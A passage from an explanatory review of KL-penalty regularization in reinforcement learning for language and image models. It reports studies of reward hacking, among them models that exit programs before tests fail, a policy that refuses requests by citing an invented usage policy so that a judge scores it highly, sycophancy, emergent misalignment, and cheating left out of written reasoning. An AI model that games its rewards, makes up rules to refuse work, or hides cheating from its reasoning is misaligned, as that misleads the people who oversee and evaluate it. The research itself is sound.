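Early stopping helps only if one knows when to stop, and choosing $\beta$ requires the same knowledge. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO's limit on each update seemed to reduce over-optimization more than the explicit penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

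Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to produce the same improvement, so equal KL doesn't mean equal over-optimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. With weak penalties (low $\beta$), most of the 6.9-billion-parameter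 models performed best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass.

The experiments tested three loss functions. Each depends on the margin $m$, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the log density ratios of the preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Loss | What it asks of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\ln\sigma(m)$ | As large as possible |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | At least 1 |
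| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | Exactly 1 |

DPO maximizes, SLiC satisfices, and IPO aims at a set point. IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same $\beta$ and was the least prone to over-optimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimization. SLiC performed about as well as DPO, so its threshold did not provide the same benefit.

The smallest models moved furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model too. This result therefore need not contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters.

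The curve for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so these fits don't show that the logarithm is needed.

Under smaller KL budgets, which anchor a model more tightly, answer length explained more of how the models' preferences had changed. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the over-optimization. A model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was only weakly related to the quality of its own summaries.

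### A judge that can be fooled

A gold model can be wrong, but some tasks have answers that a program can check. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the final answer. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that gave a score from 1 to 5 based on the problem, the correct solution and the trained model's reasoning. Both rewards also included points for formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

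| Training | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without the KL penalty as an anchor, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems as it learned to score well with the judge, and the smaller model filled its answers with extra brackets and new HTML tags. The penalty kept the larger model improving, but the smaller model's gain was no larger than the variation between runs. With an exact check instead of the judge, the models had much less to exploit, and the smaller model did about 8 percentage points worse with the penalty than without it.

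Some distortions remained even with an exact check. Without regularization, the smaller model concentrated on the easy formatting points at the expense of correct answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250 but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularization, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2% on the hardest questions.

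The comparison is somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues used only one strength for it on GSM8K, $\beta = 0.05$, carried over from other experiments. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularization either, but they tried two learning rates for it and used the better one. They ran the smaller model three times but report no spread for the larger one, so its fall to 1.9% may come from a single run.

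### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularization has no reference policy. Instead of penalizing distance, it penalizes steepness, meaning how fast the average proxy reward changes as the model's parameters change:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big\|^2.$$

At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction in which the reward becomes flatter.

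The reasoning is that two nearly identical answers should deserve nearly the same reward. If an extra bracket moves the judge's score from 1 to 5, at least one of those scores is wrong. To make this precise, say that two answers within a distance $\delta$ of each other can differ by at most $L\delta$ in true reward. Let $P$ be the probability that two answers drawn from the policy are that close but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward, where $K$ is larger than $L\delta$. The proxy's loss at predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

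$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

With $K = 3$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.022. A policy on a broad plateau has fewer such pairs, so the proxy should be more accurate there.

The full argument assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete, and a proxy can also be wrong across a whole flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might then cause reward hacking. In the GSM8K runs, at least, the gradient grew just as the hacking began.

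They also tested the methods on general instructions. They trained the reward model on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences and used GPT-4.1 Nano as the final judge. A 3-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of comparisons before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it won 44.2% with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The researchers stopped each run early based on its training win rate, so early stopping can't easily explain the KL penalty's advantage here. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated the whole process three times. Gradient regularization won twice, and resetting the reference won the third time, when the reward model was most accurate.

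### Why resets beat a weaker penalty

Resetting the reference succeeded most clearly on Reddit summaries, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's summary above the reference summary.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
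| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points in three of the four GRPO comparisons and nothing in the fourth. Several rounds at one penalty strength have the same optimum as a single round at a weaker one, so Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker penalty would work as well as resets. Using the smaller Pythia model, they compared $\beta = 0.3$ with resets against $\beta = 0.06$ without them. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the algebra predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Lowering $\beta$ from round to round while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resets did.

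Their explanation is that, within each round, the gradient jumps after the reset and the reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's own answers. The next reset moves the anchor to this flatter region, and the penalty then holds the policy near it. A weaker penalty tied to the original reference doesn't hold the policy there.

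If this account is right, a developer should keep training for a while after the reward stops rising and only then reset. Rounds of 400 steps did give better results than rounds of 200, but the researchers considered that much training prohibitive. The account also fits the finding that the method didn't help DPO, which has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. But the evidence about what happens within a round comes from one small model, and the method doesn't limit how far the policy eventually moves from its starting point.

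### Checking the judge where training will lead

Developers can also repair the score, usually by collecting fresh human labels on the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model and continuing to train the policy. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If its constants stay the same and distances add up across rounds, $k$ rounds add $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold score. Doubling the number of rounds would then double both the peak gold score and the distance at which it occurs. They didn't test this, and they expect it to hold only up to some number of rounds.

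Each round needs new labels and another training run. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask instead which answers an expert should label when the judge can be corrected only once before training. The obvious choice, a small sample of the reference model's answers, will probably miss a behaviour that the judge overrates but the reference rarely produces, as in the three-action example. The judge then still overrates that behaviour after the correction, and training makes it common.

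They prove a bound on how much this can cost. Let $\rho$ be the distribution that supplies the labelled answers, $h$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the corrected judge's score. If training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, its shortfall in penalized true reward is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C(\rho)\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - \hat r).$$

$\beta$ is the penalty strength (the paper uses the same letter for its inverse). $C(\rho)$ is the largest density ratio, relative to $\rho$, of any policy that training might produce under the rewards considered plausible. Labelling the reference's typical answers can make $C(\rho)$ enormous.

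The distribution that minimizes $C$ is called the envelope. It gives each answer a weight equal to the highest probability any of those policies would give it. To sample from it, a developer trains a model on the uncorrected judge, then draws answers from that model, keeping the rarer ones more often. Experts label the kept answers, the developer corrects the judge, and training starts again from the original model.

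In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored how complete each note was, and it overrated notes with plausible but invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for an expert physician. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions based on eight labelled notes, and the writer was then trained with DPO. The table shows the results after 128 updates, averaged over three runs.

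| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained writer) | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Typical notes from the reference | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Notes became more complete in both trained versions. But envelope sampling's overall rating of 0.658 was barely above the untrained writer's, so by that measure it prevented harm more than it improved the notes.

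The second experiment concerns sycophancy. Qwen3.8-27B answers trivia questions after a user says they believe a wrong answer, and the judge rewards agreement with the user. The only possible replies are the correct answer and the user's, so Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy exactly instead of training one. The original model's error rate was 3.1%. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge at a penalty strength of 0.25 raised it to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

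Both experiments used an anchor throughout, since DPO has one built in, but it didn't stop the judge's errors from spreading. The remedy also has drawbacks. The developer has to train a model that exploits the judge to see what such a model would do. The theory also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which the researchers say one typically can't verify.

### Penalizing only suspicious changes

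A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference even when they are improvements. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty selectively when training image generators. It ranks each image in a batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, then penalizes only the images that the proxy ranks much higher than the others do, about 10% of the total. It also resets the reference periodically and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

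Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on two tasks, rendering text legibly and following instructions about the number, colour and position of objects. HPSv3, a model of human preferences, was not used in training.

| Task | Training | Task score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (objects) | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text | KL, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
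| Text | GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Objects | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Objects | KL, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Objects | GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The unanchored model rendered text well but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The ordinary penalty prevented this loss of quality but slowed progress on the task. GARDO matched the unanchored model's task scores with much less loss of quality. On the object task, however, its HPSv3 score still fell below the untrained model's, while the ordinary penalty raised that score. A developer who cares most about overall image quality might therefore prefer the ordinary penalty.

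GARDO did best at counting beyond its training examples. After training on one to nine objects, it drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the unanchored model and 9% for the model with an ordinary penalty of 0.04.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a stronger KL penalty kept a 1-billion-parameter language model closer to its reference but limited its exploration. Suppressing only the updates where the reward model was unreliable led to a higher peak gold reward.

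In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied coding tasks where a model can pass the visible tests without solving the problem. They used a KL penalty to preserve a reference persona, meaning the character a model adopts in a given context. Reward hacking fell from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

### How the experiments chose β and judged success

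Many of these comparisons show each method near its best setting. For general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method at each model size, with access to GPT-4.1 Nano's judgments throughout. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly relied on the true reward. A developer without that information could easily choose a worse setting. The seven settings in the DPO study are more informative here because they show how quickly performance drops on either side of the best one.

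Testing very few values causes the opposite problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded a model for confidence in its own answers, and found that a penalty of 0.005 slowed the collapse in performance but didn't prevent it. The only other value in that comparison was zero, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse. The implementation matters too. In their experiments on summaries and general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues put the KL estimate in the loss. Shah and colleagues found that neither of the common estimates gives the correct gradient there, so a penalty in the reward might have done better.

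The stand-ins for true reward also vary in quality. Exact answers to maths problems are the most trustworthy. Language-model judges are less so, because a rising gold score can mean that the policy is fooling the gold model too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, a much larger model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy it evaluated. When the policy trained against a judge that reasons before scoring, its gold scores rose very high, but it had learned to refuse requests by citing a usage policy it had made up, and then to declare the refusal appropriate. The same strategy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the judge.

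Most of the policies these researchers trained were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The sycophancy experiment used a model with 27 billion parameters but replaced training with a calculation. Among developers of larger models, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped the KL penalty while the Kimi K2 team kept it, according to Ackermann and colleagues. These were decisions about whole training recipes, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect.

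There is even less evidence on agents. The experiments in this section mostly involve single answers or images, and none compares anchored and unanchored agents that can tamper with their own evaluation. Wang and colleagues expect more capable systems to progress from surface tricks, such as padding, to altering the tests, logs and tools that produce their scores.

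## What staying close preserves and what it gives up

Training can damage abilities that the score doesn't measure, even when the score is accurate. A model that learns to solve maths problems may get worse at writing code or following instructions, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Staying close to the starting model should limit this damage, but also make it harder to learn anything the starting model rarely does. Researchers have measured both effects, and since 2025 many developers have stopped keeping the model close to its starting point when training on tasks with checkable answers.

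### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget when trained by supervised fine-tuning and when trained by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model maths, chemistry or the use of software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new skill and older ones.

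Older skills barely changed as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, while gains from supervised fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a large loss of older ability.

To find the cause, the researchers studied a small network that had learned from pictures of digits and clothing. They then trained it only on digits, under a rule that accepts any even digit as the answer for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. Many ways of answering score perfectly under this rule. Suppose that, when shown a 4, the network answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20%, "8" 10% and an odd digit 10%. Removing the odd answers and keeping the even ones in the same proportions makes it perfectly accurate, with a reverse KL divergence of 0.11 nats from its original answers. Always answering "8" is just as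 accurate, but the divergence is 2.3 nats.

How much the network forgot about clothing depended on this distance, not on the training method. The best predictor was the forward KL divergence, KL(start‖new), measured only on the new task. A quadratic function of forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL, 80% for total variation distance and at most 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

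Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its example answers came from the perfect policy closest to the original model. Reinforcement learning usually ends up close to that model because it learns from the model's own answers, so it can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained old skills about as well on chemistry, so punishing mistakes doesn't seem to be why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

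Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest policy that is always right. This is the filtered reference that Dymetman derived for a vanishing KL penalty. Actual training can drift away from it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that if a model has separate parameters for each prompt, plain gradient training changes the log of the ratio between two correct answers at a rate proportional to

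$$\big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)(1 - V),$$

where $V$ is the share of answers that pass. If one correct answer starts at 30% and another at 10%, the common one keeps pulling ahead until every answer passes. Staying close is therefore a tendency of reinforcement learning, and it comes with no guarantee.

Other evidence for the link between KL and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between forward KL and lost skill was only 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation. Distance also doesn't determine which skills change. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse.

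*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested an explicit penalty at three strengths from 0.05 to 0.2 and found that a larger penalty partly reduced forgetting. Averaging the parameters of different models gave a much better trade-off.

### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's behaviour far outside the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security holes, and the models then sometimes gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It particularly concerns companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer could cause it by accident.

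Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful code or of harmful legal, medical or security advice, using a penalty of strength 0.1 with the original model as the reference. They compared the penalty with several other defences, including one that mixes in 5% of ordinary, safe examples. GPT-4o mini judged the model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

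| Training data | General, no defence | General, KL penalty | General, safe examples | Same domain, no defence | Same domain, KL penalty | Same domain, safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

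The penalty removed about nine-tenths of the general misalignment, but it also removed 31% to 62% of the behaviour the data taught. That loss matters little when the behaviour is giving bad legal advice, but the penalty could interfere with useful training in the same way. Each figure comes from a single run.

The penalty can hinder learning on harmless tasks. In one set of algebra problems, the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 30–38% correct answers on these problems. With the penalty, the model scored 0–1%, no better than before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalized model scored 48% and the ordinary one 37%.

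The penalty also did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none of them right, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 42%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 45%. In a reinforcement learning test on school maths, a penalty of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, though the test had only 100 problems.

The training process, or the way the code adds up the penalty, probably contributed to the algebra failure. The original model gives almost all its probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, so the new meaning requires enormous density ratios. That may explain part of the result, but a penalty strength of 0.1 shouldn't be enough to block learning entirely. Suppose the original model gives the required token a one-in-a-million chance, and the loss and a reverse KL penalty both average over tokens. The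 best compromise between them still gives that token about a 68% chance.

Mixing in safe examples worked best overall. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that the original model found likely but deliberately misaligned models found unlikely, and left out refusals. This barely affected learning on the harmless tasks, but 11–15% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 1–2% under the KL penalty.

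The protection from a KL penalty may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that misalignment spreads again after a little more training without the penalty. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model picks up another model's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated training data. It examines how the timing of a penalty matters, using one that starts strong and then decays.

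Stopping training early is a simpler defence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this avoided emergent misalignment completely in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. It failed with medical data, where the misalignment appeared early and couldn't be separated from learning the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds emergent misalignment less robust than earlier work implied, and suggests some of it may reflect quirks of the datasets and evaluations.

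### When models learn to cheat

Emergent misalignment can also follow from reward hacking. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). Their programming tasks had three known loopholes that let models cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests could fail. In one set-up, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them.

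All four models learned to cheat under most of the penalty strengths tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02), and they generally learned faster with weaker penalties. Broader misalignment was inconsistent. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an average misalignment score of 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% at 0.02, so there was no sign that the penalty protected it. These strengths are much lower than the 0.1 that Kaczér and colleagues used, and the training method also differs.

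The penalty may also have had a side effect. In two comparisons, the model trained with the stronger penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suspect that such a model has memorized the trick. Another possibility is that the penalty also covers the reasoning text, so a model is penalized more for mentioning cheating if its reference rarely does. The researchers don't claim that the stronger penalty caused the difference, since they had only one run at each strength.

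These results contrast with the persona experiments by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, where a KL penalty nearly eliminated cheating on coding tasks. A penalty can suppress cheating when it is strong enough and its reference rarely cheats in the same situation, but a weak penalty may only delay the cheating.

### Why many developers dropped the penalty

Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the original model has become common in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), an influential training recipe based on GRPO, has no such penalty and relies on a limit on each update. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that DAPO also loosens this limit, so that a token's probability can rise by 28% before the algorithm stops pushing it up.

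The usual argument for dropping the penalty, as Dymetman summarizes it, is that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. A model that learns to work through a problem over thousands of words has to move far from one that answers in a paragraph. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty, as do the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. According to the Olmo 3 technical report, removing it allowed less restricted updates without causing over-optimization or instability.

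How much a penalty helps also depends on the task, as the maths experiments with an exact checker showed. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model says that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

The training method in the 2025 Kimi K2 technical report keeps a penalty for departing from the policy that generated the current batch of answers, rather than from the original model. Like PPO's step limit, this steadies training but doesn't stop the model from gradually drifting far from where it started. To reduce forgetting, the method adds a separate loss on selected high-quality examples, which resembles the mixing that worked well against emergent misalignment.

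In November 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that training in practice often uses little or no KL term. So Cohen and colleagues' 2024 claim that all leading language models have one is out of date, at least for models whose developers publish their methods. Guarantees that assume a KL limit don't apply to training runs without one, even if those runs stay close to the reference model.

Li and colleagues show that training without the penalty risks changing the reference's mix of correct and wrong answers among those a checker accepts. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a flawed checker that accepted one particular wrong answer to each problem as well as the correct one. Before training, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, the figure averaged 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and 16.0% when all 64 shared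 the same one.

The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all of them. When only one problem accepts the answer, the other 63 make it less likely. The increase in the shared case wasn't reliable at this learning rate, since half of the ten runs ended below 12.8%. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs ended higher, by 60 percentage points on average. But a strong penalty also reduced accuracy in this task, from 97.8% to 82.1% at $\beta = 0.3$.

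### Does training go beyond the starting model?

Reinforcement learning may only strengthen what a model already does, without teaching it anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, using pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they were trained from overtook them when both had many attempts.

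Suppose a starting model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. It averages 25.5% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training raises its success rate to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average with one attempt rises to 50%, but more attempts no longer improve it.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that most training runs are too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Unlike DAPO, ProRL keeps a KL penalty and periodically resets its reference to the current model. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. The result shows that a model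 can move far from its starting point while training with a KL penalty. It does not show that a fixed reference would allow this, because repeated resets weaken the pressure to stay close to the original model.

Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that pass@1024 usually fell after training on maths, especially on maths benchmarks. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%, and accuracy with one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

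They also compared the methods that the Qwen model used before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers. These methods may not be new, because a method that the starting model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

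Higher coverage doesn't require a new method either. If a model finds the right approach once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 10% chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the approach a hundred times as common, the model is nearly certain to find it in the same number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. The two sides' results are compatible if training makes some rare methods common and others even rarer.

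A weak KL penalty still allows a model to become almost always right when its reference is almost always wrong. With a right-or-wrong reward and a reference that is right once in a million attempts, the optimal policy is right half the time at $\beta \approx 0.072$ and almost always at $\beta = 0.001$. Sampling is the harder limit, because training can't reward an answer the model never produces. With 16 attempts per round, a one-in-a-million answer would turn up about once in 62,500 rounds.

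### Penalizing changes only among correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, proposes a KL penalty called CoKL that doesn't discourage gains in accuracy. Let $Z$ be a policy's share of correct answers, and let $+$ and $-$ mark its distributions among correct and incorrect answers. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

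$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\|Z_\pi) + Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+\|\pi^+) + (1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^-\|\pi^-).$$

The first part penalizes any change in accuracy, and the last penalizes changes in the mix of mistakes. CoKL keeps only the comparison among correct answers:

$$\max_\pi\ Z_\pi - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+\|\pi^+).$$

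Whatever the value of $\beta$, the best policy is always right and gives correct answers in the same proportions as the reference. If the reference is right 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under a full penalty is right 45% of the time with reverse KL and 59% with forward KL. However, answers that fool the checker also keep their share of the accepted answers, as they do under an ordinary penalty.

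The method first collects the reference's answers that the checker accepts. During later training, it raises the probability of these answers and subtracts a correction based on the current model's own correct answers, so that the penalty affects only the mix of correct answers. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on maths and then on general chat. In the table, a maths score of 100 means that the model kept all its maths ability from before chat training, and 0 means that it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means that the model's chat ability improved as much as it did without a penalty.

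| Penalty | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse KL | 68.4 | 85.2 | 26.4 | 101.8 | −340.1 | 78.3 |
| Full forward KL | 70.9 | 92.6 | 72.9 | 98.1 | 45.3 | 101.7 |
| CoKL | 72.4 | 100.5 | 75.1 | 101.5 | 45.8 | 104.0 |

Forward KL retained more maths than reverse KL at every model size, and the gap was large for the two bigger models. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that forward KL predicts forgetting slightly better. CoKL's advantage over full forward KL was much smaller, at 0.5 to 2.2 points in maths and 2.3 to 7.9 in chat. The score of −340 means the 4-billion-parameter model lost about 4.4 times as much as it did without a penalty, but the scale exaggerates differences if the unpenalized model forgot little.

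Most of CoKL's protection comes from rehearsing the reference's correct answers. Without this rehearsal, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's maths score fell from 75.1 to 3.9. *The Choice of Divergence* explores alternatives to reverse KL, including forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to preserve variety during training.

### When the other players are human

Staying close to human behaviour can directly improve performance when success depends on what people do. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both move to their own right or both move to their own left. A system that practises only against copies of itself can settle on either rule, but only moving right works among people who keep right.

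The board game Diplomacy poses this problem on a larger scale. Seven players move at the same time, and they need allies to win. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) describes an agent trained without any human data. Its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games, which suggests that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman performance in Diplomacy.

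Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an anchored alternative, piKL, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It predicts how people would play, estimates the value $Q(a)$ of each action against the expected play of the others, and chooses

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

This is the KL-penalized solution, with $\lambda$ as the penalty strength and a model of human play as the reference. In the driving example, suppose people move right 90% of the time and a safe pass is worth 1 point. Moving right has a value of 0.9 and moving left has a value of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent moves right about 98% of the time. The action that is more likely under the reference also has the higher expected reward, because the reward depends on matching people.

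In a version of Diplomacy without conversation, piKL predicted human moves as well as imitation did but played much better. In chess and Go, anchoring the search to human play made the programs both stronger and better at predicting human moves, whereas plain search had made Maia's predictions worse.

Later agents did well against people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, in which its two agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, which Meta announced the same year, also negotiated in written English and used piKL to predict and plan moves. Over 40 online games, it averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those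 who played more than one game. These results reflect whole systems, including Cicero's language model, so they don't measure how much the anchor added.

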